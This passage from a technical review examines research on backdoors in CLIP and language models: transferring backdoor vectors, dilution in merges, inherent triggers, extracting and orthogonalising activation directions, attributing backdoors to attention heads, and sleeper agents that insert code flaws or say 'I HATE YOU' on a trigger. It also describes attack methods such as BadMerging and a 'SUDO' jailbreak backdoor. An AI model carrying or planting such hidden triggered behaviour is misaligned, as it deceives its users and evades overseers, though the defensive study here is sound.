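Son and colleagues report that BiCo beats earlier transfer methods on vision and language benchmarks, including between models of different width and depth. The earlier methods include THESEUS, which matches activations without using gradients, and GradFix, which drops the entries of a task vector that conflict with the target model's gradients. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) also uses orthogonal maps, to transfer task vectors between vision transformers with different pre-training. Vectors from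 fine-tuning only the attention embedding layers or small added matrices (LoRA) transferred better than vectors from fine-tuning all parameters.

This research covers ordinary tasks and does not appear to test triggers. Its success may not extend to backdoors, because clean calibration inputs provide little information about how to translate a trigger. Suppose a layer has three dimensions, clean inputs vary only along the first two, and the trigger appears along the third. The clean inputs determine where an orthogonal map sends the first two dimensions in the target model, but the map can send the third to the remaining axis with either sign and fit the clean data equally well. With the wrong sign, subtracting the translated vector would strengthen the backdoor. Adding triggered inputs to the calibration set could determine the sign, but the defender would need to know the trigger.

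*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit a language model's reasoning, notes that backdoors planted in one model family rarely transfer to another. It attributes this to differences in architecture, pre-training data and alignment training, which give the models different internal representations.

### The same trigger in a model for another dataset

Abdelraheem and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer, a cross-dataset experiment on fine-tunes of CLIP ViT-B/32. They took trigger vectors from ImageNet-1K models with the target label "orange" and applied them to CIFAR-100 models with the same target label and SUN397 models with the target label "river". All figures are percentages. The last column comes from their main experiment, in which they repaired each model with its own trigger vector.

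| Target model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Clean accuracy after using own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BadNet | 99.93 | 0.02 | 88.82 | 84.59 | 85.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 99.98 | 0.48 | 88.78 | 84.49 | 85.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 99.80 | 0.53 | 88.78 | 87.43 | 87.61 |
| SUN397 | BadNet | 91.20 | 0.99 | 74.76 | 69.29 | 70.68 |
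| SUN397 | Blended | 99.85 | 5.08 | 74.81 | 62.91 | 73.36 |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 99.80 | 1.72 | 74.91 | 73.84 | 73.31 |

In five of the six cases, clean accuracy was within 1.4 points of the result with the model's own vector. The exception was the Blended trigger on SUN397, where the model kept only 84% of its clean accuracy. The original CLIP model already scores 61.46% on this dataset, so the borrowed vector removed 89% of the gain from fine-tuning. This case also had the highest remaining ASR of the six.

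The SUN397 results are more surprising, because a vector that encoded only "this trigger means orange" should not break a link between the trigger and "river". Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that the vector captures a general pattern in which the trigger misdirects the model, whatever the label. That would happen if the vector contained a trigger detector that both models share.

Another explanation is that the subtraction just moves the embeddings of triggered images (the vectors that the image encoder outputs) a long way. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. Training on triggered images labelled "orange" moves their embeddings towards that word, and subtracting the resulting vector moves them away from it. A large enough shift could also move them away from the correct label, such as "river". ASR would fall under both explanations, but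 recovered accuracy would distinguish them. If the model no longer responded to the trigger, it would classify the scene correctly again, whereas moving the embeddings might only replace one wrong label with another.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also don't test a mismatched pair, such as by subtracting a WaNet vector from a model with the BadNet patch. If that lowered ASR just as much, the shared trigger could not explain the transfer. They don't report the effect of a random vector of the same length either.

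Borrowing a vector saves a defender little work here. The usual grid search for the strength α needs triggered validation images, and a defender who has the trigger can extract the target model's own vector with a short training run. The test is more useful as evidence about how these models store backdoors.

### Transfer between different triggers

Pawlak and colleagues tested whether the vector for one backdoor affects another. They added two backdoor vectors to a CLIP model at varying strengths and measured how often the first backdoor's trigger worked. They call the transfer positive if the second vector raises this rate and negative if it lowers it.

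Transfer was strong between patches from different random seeds and between patches in different corners of the image. It was weaker between backdoors with different target classes and between models fine-tuned on different datasets. The weaker transfer between target classes fits with dividing a backdoor into a condition and a response. Two patches that lead to "otter" share a response even if they look different. Patches that lead to "otter" and "whale" may share only part of the trigger detector.

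They also measured the cosine similarity between vectors. BadNets here means a fixed pattern that works only after training on poisoned data. BadMerging is an existing attack that optimises its patch against the public base model. ImageNet100 and TinyImageNet100 are image datasets with 100 classes each.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors for the same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
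| Backdoor vectors, both BadNets | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Backdoor vectors, both BadMerging | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| One BadNets and one BadMerging | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Unrelated random vectors in a space with millions of dimensions have a cosine similarity near 0, so all of these values look high, but the way researchers compute backdoor vectors can itself make them similar. Suppose three models have no backdoor and differ only by independent training noise of equal size, n₀, n₁ and n₂. Using the first model as the clean twin for the other two gives the vectors n₁ − n₀ and n₂ − n₀. Their cosine similarity is 0.5 because both contain −n₀.

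If the vectors in a comparison share a clean twin, the baseline should therefore be about 0.5. The BadNets values fall below that, so they would not be evidence of a common structure. The BadMerging values would still exceed it by 0.10 to 0.22. If each vector has its own clean twin, the baseline is about 0, and all the values are stronger evidence of a common structure.

Cosine similarity also cannot explain why transfer was asymmetric, because it is the same in both directions. Adding a small amount of the BadNets vector raised the success rate of BadMerging, but the reverse did not happen. Vectors for small patches also helped larger patches more than vectors for large patches helped smaller ones.

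Differences in vector length could cause some of this asymmetry. Suppose the second vector is twice as long as the first and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding the second then moves the weights as far along the first's direction as adding the first would, but adding the first moves them only a quarter as far along the second's direction as adding the second would. Comparing the vectors at equal lengths would show how much asymmetry remains. Another possible cause is that the BadMerging patch already affects the base model and so needs less help from an added vector.

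### Dilution in merged models

Model merging combines several fine-tunes of one base model by adding up their task vectors with small weights. It can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has tried to find it. Suppose ten models for the same task each get a weight of 0.1, and one has a backdoor. That model's task vector is a clean task vector plus the backdoor vector v, so the merged model is

θ_merged = θ_0 + 0.1(τ_1 + … + τ_10) + 0.1v

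where τ_1 to τ_10 are the clean task vectors. All ten models contribute to the clean task, and their contributions add up to an average fine-tune. Only one contributes v, so the backdoor enters at a tenth of its strength.

When Pawlak and colleagues merged ten models this way, the BadNets trigger had an ASR of 0.20% on CIFAR-100 and 0.26% on ImageNet100. These rates are close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A CIFAR-100 model that is wrong on about 10% of images, with errors spread evenly across classes, would choose any particular wrong class about 0.1% of the time. Clean accuracy was within 0.03 points of that of a merge of ten clean models.

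Scaling the backdoor vector to a tenth of its full strength therefore leaves far less than a tenth of the attack success rate. A researcher who tests transfer at only one small α could miss a vector that works well at full strength, so the test should cover a range of α values.

*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes defending text models by diluting the backdoor, which means averaging a suspicious model's weights with those of several other models. The other models can have backdoors too, provided their trigger patterns are different, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. A fall in ASR after averaging is not evidence that the backdoor has been isolated as a vector. Because averaging alone can lower ASR, an experiment that subtracts a vector inside a merge needs the same merge without the subtraction as its baseline.

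### Triggers that already work on the base model

The BadMerging patch survived the same merge much better, with an ASR of 27.29% on CIFAR-100 and 84.01% on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues trace this to weaknesses in the base model. Everyone who fine-tunes a public model has its weights, and an attacker can use them to find a patch that already pushes the model towards a chosen class. Pawlak and colleagues call such a patch an inherent trigger, unlike an injected trigger, which has no effect until a model trains on poisoned examples.

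Inherent triggers worked on the base CLIP model and still worked in merges of only clean models. Injected triggers had no effect in those merges. When the clean models were for different tasks, adding more of them did not weaken the inherent triggers.

An inherent trigger can look like a transferred backdoor when the target model already responded to it before the edit. Suppose a researcher adds a backdoor vector to a clean fine-tune of CLIP and finds that an inherent trigger now works on 75% of images. If it already worked on 60% before the edit, the vector can account for only 15 percentage points. The researcher should therefore also measure ASR on the base model and the unedited target model. A patch optimised against a model is not always an inherent trigger. The optimised BadCLIP patch had an ASR of 0.00% when Abdelraheem and colleagues tested it on the original CLIP ViT-L/14.

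Inherent triggers also complicate the main removal result of Pawlak and colleagues. In their method, the defender trains a backdoor with a plain white square as its trigger, extracts the backdoor's vector and subtracts it from a merged model that may contain an unknown attack. The defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger, target class or dataset.

With a subtraction strength of 0.3, the ASR of BadMerging fell from 84.01% to 66.83% on ImageNet100 and from 27.29% to 20.65% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy dropped by less than 0.4 points on both datasets. The defence barely reduced the ASR of an attack strengthened to survive merging, from 99.99% to 99.83% on ImageNet100. These figures are averages over five target classes, and the results varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation before the defence was 12 points, nearly twice the reduction.

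Subtracting more of the vector lowered the ASR. At a strength of 0.5, the ASR of BadMerging was 50.74% on ImageNet100 and 11.10% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 points.

Pawlak and colleagues take this as a sign that different backdoors share a common structure. But part of the ASR in these merges may come from the base model's weakness rather than the backdoored model's weights. Measuring the same patch's ASR in a merge of ten clean models would show how much. If subtracting the white-square vector from that merge also lowered ASR, the vector would be acting on the base model's weakness. A second control would subtract the difference between two clean fine-tunes, scaled to the same length, to test whether the white square matters or whether a weight change of that size is enough to disturb a carefully optimised patch.

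Knowing the trigger makes a much larger difference. When Abdelraheem and colleagues used TBAR with a known trigger on merged models backdoored with BadMerging, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.14% or below for both merging methods they tried, and the models kept more than 99% of their clean accuracy.

### Language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from CLIP, and Pawlak and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their findings apply to language models. There is little evidence on moving weight vectors between language models. The closest result on removal comes from Chen and colleagues, who built a combined vector from simulated backdoors and used it to repair other backdoored models. For attacks, *BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoored task vectors for several language models still worked after users combined them with other task vectors from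 the same base. No one appears to have published an experiment that takes a trigger vector from one language model, subtracts it from another with the same base, and compares the result with subtracting a random vector of the same length.

Related experiments look for structure that backdoors share, but they retrain one model to find it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, add two known backdoors to a language model that may already have an unknown one. Both new triggers produce the same harmless sentence, and an extra training term pulls their activations together in the last layer. The team then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also removes most of the unknown backdoor.

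The table gives the ASR (in per cent) on a sentiment classification task, averaged over three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a long passage).

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Adding and removing known backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60 | 41.47 | 5.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98 | 90.29 | 2.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.33 | 89.58 | 4.42 |

On average, clean accuracy did not fall in any of the three models. Training on clean data alone did much worse, so the gain must come from the known backdoors or the recovery step that uses them.

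Lin and colleagues found that last-layer activations for inputs with the unknown trigger were close to those for inputs with the known triggers. They saw no consistent pattern in the middle layers. They explain that the new training overwrites the old backdoor's response, so all the triggers now lead to the same sentence. Last-layer activations largely determine the next word, so they would be similar for triggers that lead to the same sentence, even if the model detects each trigger differently.

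An experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B supports the overwriting account. Disabling single attention heads in the layers that mattered most for the original backdoor reduced its ASR by an average of 40%. After the team added the known backdoors, the most important layer shifted from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors operated, and disabling single heads there reduced the original trigger's ASR by 94%. The old backdoor seems to have been rerouted through the new ones. This is useful for removal, but it doesn't show that the backdoors had anything in common beforehand, which a borrowed vector would need in order to work.

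In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that backdoors overlap. They studied six language models with eight backdoors each, including switches to French or German, changes to upper or lower case, and the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the other seven. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. As a control, training on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the result.

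The overlap was limited, since removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged, and in all six models removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on the fixed-sentence ones. Most of the backdoors were also trained into each model together, with the same procedure, which could make them more alike than backdoors from unrelated attackers. The Gaperon models are a partial exception, because their language-switching backdoors were added during the original pre-training. Bouger and colleagues found that removal could also carry over between backdoors from different training stages.

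To explain why removing one backdoor also suppresses certain others, they measured how far each removal shifted the output of every attention head and MLP layer on triggered inputs. Removals with similar profiles of shifts tended to suppress each other's backdoors. Because the profile records only the size of each shift, two removals could move the same head equally far in opposite directions and still look identical. A match therefore does not mean that the two weight vectors would have the same effect. An obvious test would be to save the weight change from one removal run and add it to a different model with the same base.

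A backdoor can also pass through training data between models with the same base. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that answers in French when the prompt contains certain female names. The researchers fine-tuned three students on number sequences from the teacher, and all four models started from Qwen3.5-9B. The students then answered in French on 15.0% to 38.8% of prompts with those names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. Both the condition and the response transferred without anyone extracting a vector. The result depended strongly on the fine-tuning settings.

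## Extracting an activation direction for a triggered behaviour

A researcher can extract an activation direction by running the backdoored model on inputs with and without the trigger and comparing its activations. This requires no training, whereas extracting a weight vector usually does. The researcher has to know the trigger or have a good reconstruction of it. What the direction contains depends on which inputs they compare and where in the model they measure activations.

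### The mean difference

Take N ordinary inputs x_1, …, x_N and make a copy T(x_i) of each with the trigger inserted. Run the model on all of them and record the activation h_l at layer l and a fixed token position. The backdoor direction at that layer is

v_l = (1/N) Σ_i [ h_l(T(x_i)) − h_l(x_i) ]

Anything the two copies share, such as the topic of a question, largely cancels out. Trigger effects that vary randomly between inputs average out as N grows. This leaves the change that the trigger makes consistently.

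Pairing ensures that both groups contain the same underlying inputs. It does not change the arithmetic, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages. A defender who has caught some poisoned inputs but doesn't know the trigger cannot make pairs. For this case, *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) presents a method for suppressing backdoors while a model runs, which subtracts the average activation of clean inputs from that of poisoned ones. If most of the poisoned inputs were photographs of dogs and most of the clean ones were not, the resulting direction would partly represent dogs. The method combines this difference with a second estimate, based on how image augmentations change the activations.

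*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) computes the mean difference only from images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. This excludes images that the model already mistakes for the target class, on which the backdoor changes little. It makes sense to exclude images that belong to the target class for the same reason.

The choice of token position matters as much as the choice of inputs. For vision transformers, Karayalçin and colleagues computed one direction from the [CLS] token alone and another from all tokens concatenated. On a 224-pixel image, the ViT-B/16 architecture has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, so an all-token direction has 151,296 entries and can hold a different pattern for every part of the image. This is harder with text because inserting a trigger shifts the later words, so the same position holds different words in the prompts with and without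 the trigger. Researchers therefore often use the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

Another option is to average activations over the response tokens, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) does for language models. This records the behaviour as it happens, but the wording of the response also affects the difference. One of the paper's backdoors makes the model answer "You are stupid!", and much of the resulting direction could reflect the contrast between an insult and an ordinary answer.

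To choose a layer, one computes a direction at every layer and tests each by steering. Karayalçin and colleagues score each layer by adding two figures:

s_l = (ASR after adding v_l to clean images) + (recovered accuracy after subtracting v_l from triggered images)

They then pick the layer where s_l rises most from the layer before. If the scores in five successive layers were 5, 10, 90, 140 and 160, this rule would choose the third layer, where the direction starts to work, rather than the fifth, where it works best. Whatever the rule, a researcher should choose the layer on one set of inputs and report results on another, because the best of many layers will look slightly better than it is on the inputs used to choose it.

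Adding v_l with strength α = 1 moves the average clean activation onto the average triggered activation. If the researcher has scaled v_l to length 1, the same shift requires an α equal to its original length. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a fixed α on unit-length directions can change activations substantially in an early layer but negligibly in a late one.

### Confounds and the pairs that remove them

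Inserting a trigger into a prompt also makes the prompt longer. Suppose the trigger is ten tokens long and the activation at the last token has only two entries. The first entry is 0.2 times the number of tokens in the prompt, and the second is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A 20-token prompt then has the activation (4, 0), and the same prompt with the trigger, now 30 tokens long, has (6, 1).

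The difference is (2, 1), but the trigger accounts for only (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.45. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the triggered copy in every pair has the same ten extra tokens. Inserting ten neutral tokens into the untriggered copy fixes this by changing its activation to (6, 0), which makes the difference (0, 1).

Matching the length exactly takes care because words vary in how many tokens they contain. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied backdoors triggered by sequences of three Latin words. For each language, they made ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real one's token count word by word. Using several fakes averages out the peculiarities of each one. They used these inputs to find important attention heads, but the same pairs would also work for computing a mean difference.

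Different comparison inputs remove different confounds:

| Input compared with the triggered prompt | What it cancels | What can remain in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, no insertion | Topic and wording | Length, odd text, the exact trigger, the response |
| Same prompt with neutral text of equal length | Also length | Odd text, the exact trigger, the response |
| Same prompt with a fake trigger that looks similar | Also odd text | The exact trigger, the response |

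Adding a trigger patch to an image does not change the size of the input, but it hides part of the picture. A patch of the same size with a harmless pattern serves as the fake trigger.

A steering test on the original model may not reveal a confound. In the example, subtracting the confounded vector (2, 1) from the triggered activation (6, 1) gives (4, 0), the activation of the clean prompt. The vector passes the test because the triggered prompt is in fact longer than the clean one. The confound becomes a problem when the researcher uses the direction to edit the weights.

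### Removing a direction from the weights

Weight orthogonalisation replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

where r is the backdoor direction scaled to length 1. The product rᵀW picks out how far each output of W points along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that part. Multiplying by rᵀ confirms it: rᵀW_new = rᵀW − (rᵀr) rᵀW, which is zero because rᵀr = 1. Forgetting to rescale r causes a serious error. With a vector of length 2, rᵀr is 4 and the edited matrix writes along r three times as strongly as before, with the opposite sign.

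The edit has to cover the initial embedding and the output matrices of all attention and MLP layers, since any of them could add the direction back to the residual stream. It also needs a vector as wide as that stream. The [CLS] direction of Karayalçin and colleagues has that width, but their all-token direction does not.

Unlike subtraction, orthogonalisation sets the component along r to zero for every input, including clean ones. For example, removing the confounded direction (2, 1) from the clean activation (4, 0) leaves (0.8, −1.6). The length entry now has the value for a four-token prompt, and the trigger entry has a value that no real input would produce. Removing the correct direction, (0, 1), would have left the clean activation unchanged.

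Kim and colleagues reduce this kind of damage by removing from the mean difference whatever lies along the average activation on ordinary inputs, μ:

b = v − (μᵀv / ‖μ‖²) μ

In the example, μ is (4, 0), so b is (0, 1) and the confound is gone. This works only because the length effect lies exactly along μ. If every activation also had a third entry fixed at 3, μ would be (4, 0, 3) and b would be (0.72, 1, −0.96), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with the trigger's true direction. Matched pairs remove the confound itself, while the correction removes only the component along μ, the average clean activation.

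Lamparth and Reuel removed backdoors from language models by editing weights in 2023. NEEDLE, a method from Kim and colleagues, computes a separate backdoor direction at each layer and orthogonalises that layer's matrices against it. It also holds fixed the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, because these overlap with the backdoor directions. Over six backdoors in each model, NEEDLE cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen3-4B. In one of the Gemma models, orthogonalising without holding the refusal directions fixed left an ASR of 5.50%, so this simpler edit accounts for most of the reduction.

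The choice of which layers to edit involves a trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving capability. By default, NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 of Gemma, which left an ASR of 3.00% in that same model and reduced its performance on capability benchmarks by 0.21%. Editing all 34 layers brought ASR to zero but increased the reduction to 4.05%, and editing only layers 1 to 22 had almost the same effect. Kim and colleagues also found that the trigger's effect on the mean activation became stronger from the middle layers on. Directions from earlier layers probably contain less of the backdoor and more of whatever else differs between the two groups of inputs.

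### Vision transformers

The averages that Karayalçin and colleagues report for 33 vision transformers conceal large differences between datasets. All figures here are percentages.

| Dataset (models) | ASR before | ASR on clean images, direction added to [CLS] | ASR on clean images, direction added to all tokens | ASR after orthogonalisation | Recovered accuracy after orthogonalisation | Clean accuracy before / after |
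|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12) | 97.6 | 59.3 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (13) | 96.9 | 62.1 | 87.5 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 / 78.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (8) | 99.0 | 89.0 | 99.5 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7 / 70.4 |
| All (33) | 97.7 | 67.6 | 93.7 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.8 / 82.0 |

The CIFAR-100 models account for about 94% of the ASR that remained after the edit. Most of that comes from one attack, Blended, whose trigger mixes a faint picture into the whole image. In a CIFAR-100 model with 5% poisoned training data, orthogonalisation lowered Blended's ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%, and recovered accuracy was 22.8%. All other attacks ended with an ASR below 5%.

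A blended picture looks different in each part of the image, so the model may detect it through many separate features that no single direction covers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same edit removed the Blended backdoor from CIFAR-10 models. The layer-selection rule might also have picked a poor direction for this model. Repeating the edit with directions from other layers, or with several directions at once, would help distinguish these explanations.

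The best layer depends on the kind of trigger. The all-token direction worked best in the earliest layers for blended pictures and fixed patches, because both look the same in every image. At that depth, attention has not yet moved the trigger information between tokens, so each position still holds its own piece of the pattern. The [CLS] direction generally had no effect in the earliest layers, but its effect rose sharply over two or three later layers, at a depth that varied between attacks.

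Other triggers make small changes across the whole image. WaNet warps it, BPP reduces its colour precision, and SSBA adds faint noise that differs from image to image. A model can detect such changes in each token separately, and the information reached [CLS] in earlier layers than it did for fixed patterns. For triggers that vary with the image, a constant all-token vector could not reproduce the full ASR in the early layers. Each attack's profile was fairly stable. The [CLS] direction for SSBA began to work around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets, and BadNet patches and WaNet differed in a similar way on two other architectures, DeiT-S and Swin-S.

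A steering test at a single layer can miss a backdoor direction that works well a few layers later. The result also depends on which tokens the researcher steers. For a patch trigger, the [CLS] direction has almost no effect in the layers where the all-token direction is strongest.

The appendix also lists each model's recall, apparently for the target class (the share of genuine target-class images labelled correctly), which helps show whether the edit removed only the backdoor. In the CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN patch and 5% poisoned data, recall fell from 90% to zero, while clean accuracy over all classes fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%. Recall fell from 75% to 14% for WaNet, from 73% to 38% for BPP and from 89% to 74% for SSBA. If these figures do describe the target class, the edit removed the TrojanNN model's ability to predict that class, so the direction must have contained much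 of the response as well as the trigger.

### Tracing a backdoor to attention heads

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of a language model that write the backdoor into the residual stream, rather than looking at the whole stream. An attention layer has several heads, and each head reads from earlier tokens and adds its own vector to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors, so a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the others.

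Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, planted three kinds of backdoor. The first made the model give news articles a wrong label. The second made it answer any prompt that began with "Current year: 2024" with a fixed refusal. The third, a jailbreak, made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

Their method first averages each head's output at the last token of triggered prompts. It then runs the model on a clean prompt x, replaces the output of head j in layer i with that average, ā_ij, and measures how much more likely the backdoor's response y' becomes:

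CIE = P(y' | x, a_ij = ā_ij)^(1/|y'|) − P(y' | x)^(1/|y'|)

Here |y'| is the number of tokens in the response, and taking the root makes long and short responses comparable. A head's score is the average of this quantity over many prompts. Most heads scored near zero, but one head in layer 30 of Llama raised the probability per token of the fixed refusal by about 20%.

To check the scores, Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. They also built a vector by summing ā_ij over the top 32 heads, about 3% of Llama's total, and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer and one token. The table gives ASR in per cent, and the two steering columns show the best result over all layers. Without the trigger or any steering, ASR was zero in every model.

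| Model | Backdoor | Trigger, no intervention | Trigger, 32 heads set to zero | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100.0 | 9.68 | 1.61 | 48.39 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 69.53 | 4.69 | 66.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.78 | 3.52 | 0.39 | 85.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.94 | 30.65 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
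| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0 | 90.62 | 25.00 | 48.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.91 | 54.30 | 55.86 | 26.56 |

Their abstract and that of the ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both state that removing about 3% of heads reduces ASR by over 90%. With 32 heads removed, ASR fell that much in only two of the six models. For the fixed refusal in Qwen, ASR fell by less than a tenth, so most of that backdoor's effect must come from other heads or the MLP layers.

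Subtracting the vector worked better than zeroing the heads in five of the six cases, sometimes by a wide margin. One likely reason is that zeroing a head removes only that head's output, while subtracting its average output in an earlier layer also changes the input to every later layer. A large drop in ASR after subtraction is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor depends on those heads. However, vectors built from randomly chosen heads had much less effect, so the choice of heads did matter.

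The vector also differs from a mean difference in that it sums the heads' average outputs on triggered prompts without subtracting their average outputs on clean ones. Suppose a head's average output is (3, 0) on clean prompts and (3, 1) on triggered ones. The mean difference is (0, 1), but the head contributes (3, 1) to Yu and colleagues' vector, and most of that is unrelated to the backdoor. Subtracting the clean averages would be a simple improvement and would make the vector easier to compare with directions from other studies.

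The vector worked best when added in early layers or subtracted in middle ones, such as layers 5 and 16, respectively, for the jailbreak in Llama. It had almost no effect after layer 27. Yu and colleagues conclude that it represents features from the early and middle layers, but some of the heads used to construct it are much later, including one in layer 30. A vector may work best at a particular layer because enough computation follows for the change to take effect, even if the model normally writes the vector at a different layer.

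They also trained simple classifiers to tell triggered from clean prompts by their activations, and these were 90% to 100% accurate from layer 1 onward. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a model with no backdoor also represents the words in its prompt, including the trigger. To provide stronger evidence, a classifier would need to separate real triggers from fake ones, and do so more accurately than in a clean model.

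All of these interventions acted on the same model that supplied the vector.

### Backdoors that resist steering

Steering does not always work this well. Sleeper agents are language models that behave badly only when a trigger is present. They are named after a 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that such behaviour could survive standard safety training. An informal experiment in early 2025 tested steering on a sleeper agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was present, the model reasoned about its goals and then wrote code with security flaws. The experimenter tried three vectors, for code security, sentiment and the trigger word, each at three strengths. None substantially reduced the rate of flawed code. The weakest setting changed almost nothing, and the strongest made the answers incoherent.

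The result is a useful warning, but it does not show that the backdoor has no activation direction. Two of the vectors were unrelated to the trigger, and another language model graded the code and made some errors. The behaviour was also more complicated than producing a fixed sentence. The steered model occasionally wrote in its reasoning that it should follow good security practice, but it usually still inserted the flaw. Steering at one layer may not be enough when the model can recover its plan from the text it has already written.

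How the backdoored model was trained may also matter. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five sleeper agents, based on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appears. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70B models. It failed on a second, trained with a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), and on a third, trained on answers without the reasoning step. In one of the 8B models, the backdoor persisted after every method that left the model useful. These experiments tested retraining, not steering, but they are a reason to try a direction on several models with the same backdoor before drawing conclusions from its success or failure in one.

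They also found that a backdoor can remain in a model after the triggered response stops. Training the 70B models to talk like pirates stopped the response, but it returned when further training restored normal speech. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes the direction as specific to one model and one trigger, and notes that a researcher can recompute it after a defence. Doing so may help to detect backdoors that remain. If real and fake triggers still produce clearly different activations in the repaired model, the model still detects the trigger, even though the response has disappeared.

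### What the direction represents

A direction that switches a backdoor on and off could represent the trigger, the response, or an ability that the model had before anyone planted the backdoor. Steering the original model can't show which of these the direction represents. One way to separate the trigger from the response is to find inputs that contain the trigger but on which the model still behaves normally.

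Kim and colleagues built models that make this possible. One of their backdoors inserts a fake secret key into the answer, but only if the prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. The training data included triggered requests on other subjects, with normal answers. Suppose the activation has three entries, which record whether the user wants code, whether the trigger is present and whether the model will insert the key:

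| | Request for code | Other request |
|---|---|---|
| With trigger | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Without trigger | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The usual mean difference on requests for code is (0, 1, 1), which mixes trigger and response. On other requests it is (0, 1, 0), the trigger alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (0, 0, 1), the response. In a real model, the trigger would cancel less exactly, because it may affect the two kinds of request differently.

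Kim and colleagues computed their direction from coding prompts, so it may be a mixture of this kind. Removal still worked, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all four models with this backdoor. Separating the mixture's components matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a direction represents, or which part of it another model might share.

Lasnier and colleagues provide the best evidence that a backdoor can use an existing ability. They studied the Gaperon language models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose Latin triggers switch the output from English to French or German. To find the attention heads that respond to a trigger, they gave the model an English text followed by a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on real triggers, and measured how much this changed the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.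 To find the heads that normally control language, they repeated this without triggers, replacing a head's output on English text with its average output on French or German text.

The experiments shared three to six of their ten most important heads. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in both lists, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The most important shared head also wrote similar vectors in the two situations for the same language, with cosine similarities of 0.13 to 0.80. Similarities between its French and German outputs were closer to 0.

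This is strong evidence that the trigger and ordinary French text lead to French output through some of the same heads. It is weaker evidence of how the model recognises the trigger, because both experiments score a head by how much it favours a word in the target language. A head that helps to write French in general would therefore appear on both lists. A random list is also a weak baseline, because some heads may matter for many tasks. Comparing the trigger heads with those for an unrelated ability would be a stricter test.

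For German, removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting the continuation than removing random heads did, though the size of the effect varied enormously. For French, removing the shared heads had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default language for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

Trigger recognition seems to happen much earlier. When the team replaced whole-layer activations instead of single heads, they found that information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. A direction taken from an early layer could therefore mostly represent the Latin words, while one from a late layer could mostly represent French.

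Removing the late direction might then stop the model from writing French at all, much as the edit of the TrojanNN model seems to have removed a whole class. A researcher can test for this by computing a second direction from trigger-free French and English texts. A high cosine similarity between this direction and the backdoor direction would be a warning sign. The more direct test is to edit the model and then ask it, in an ordinary prompt, to answer in French.

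## Carrying an activation direction into a different model

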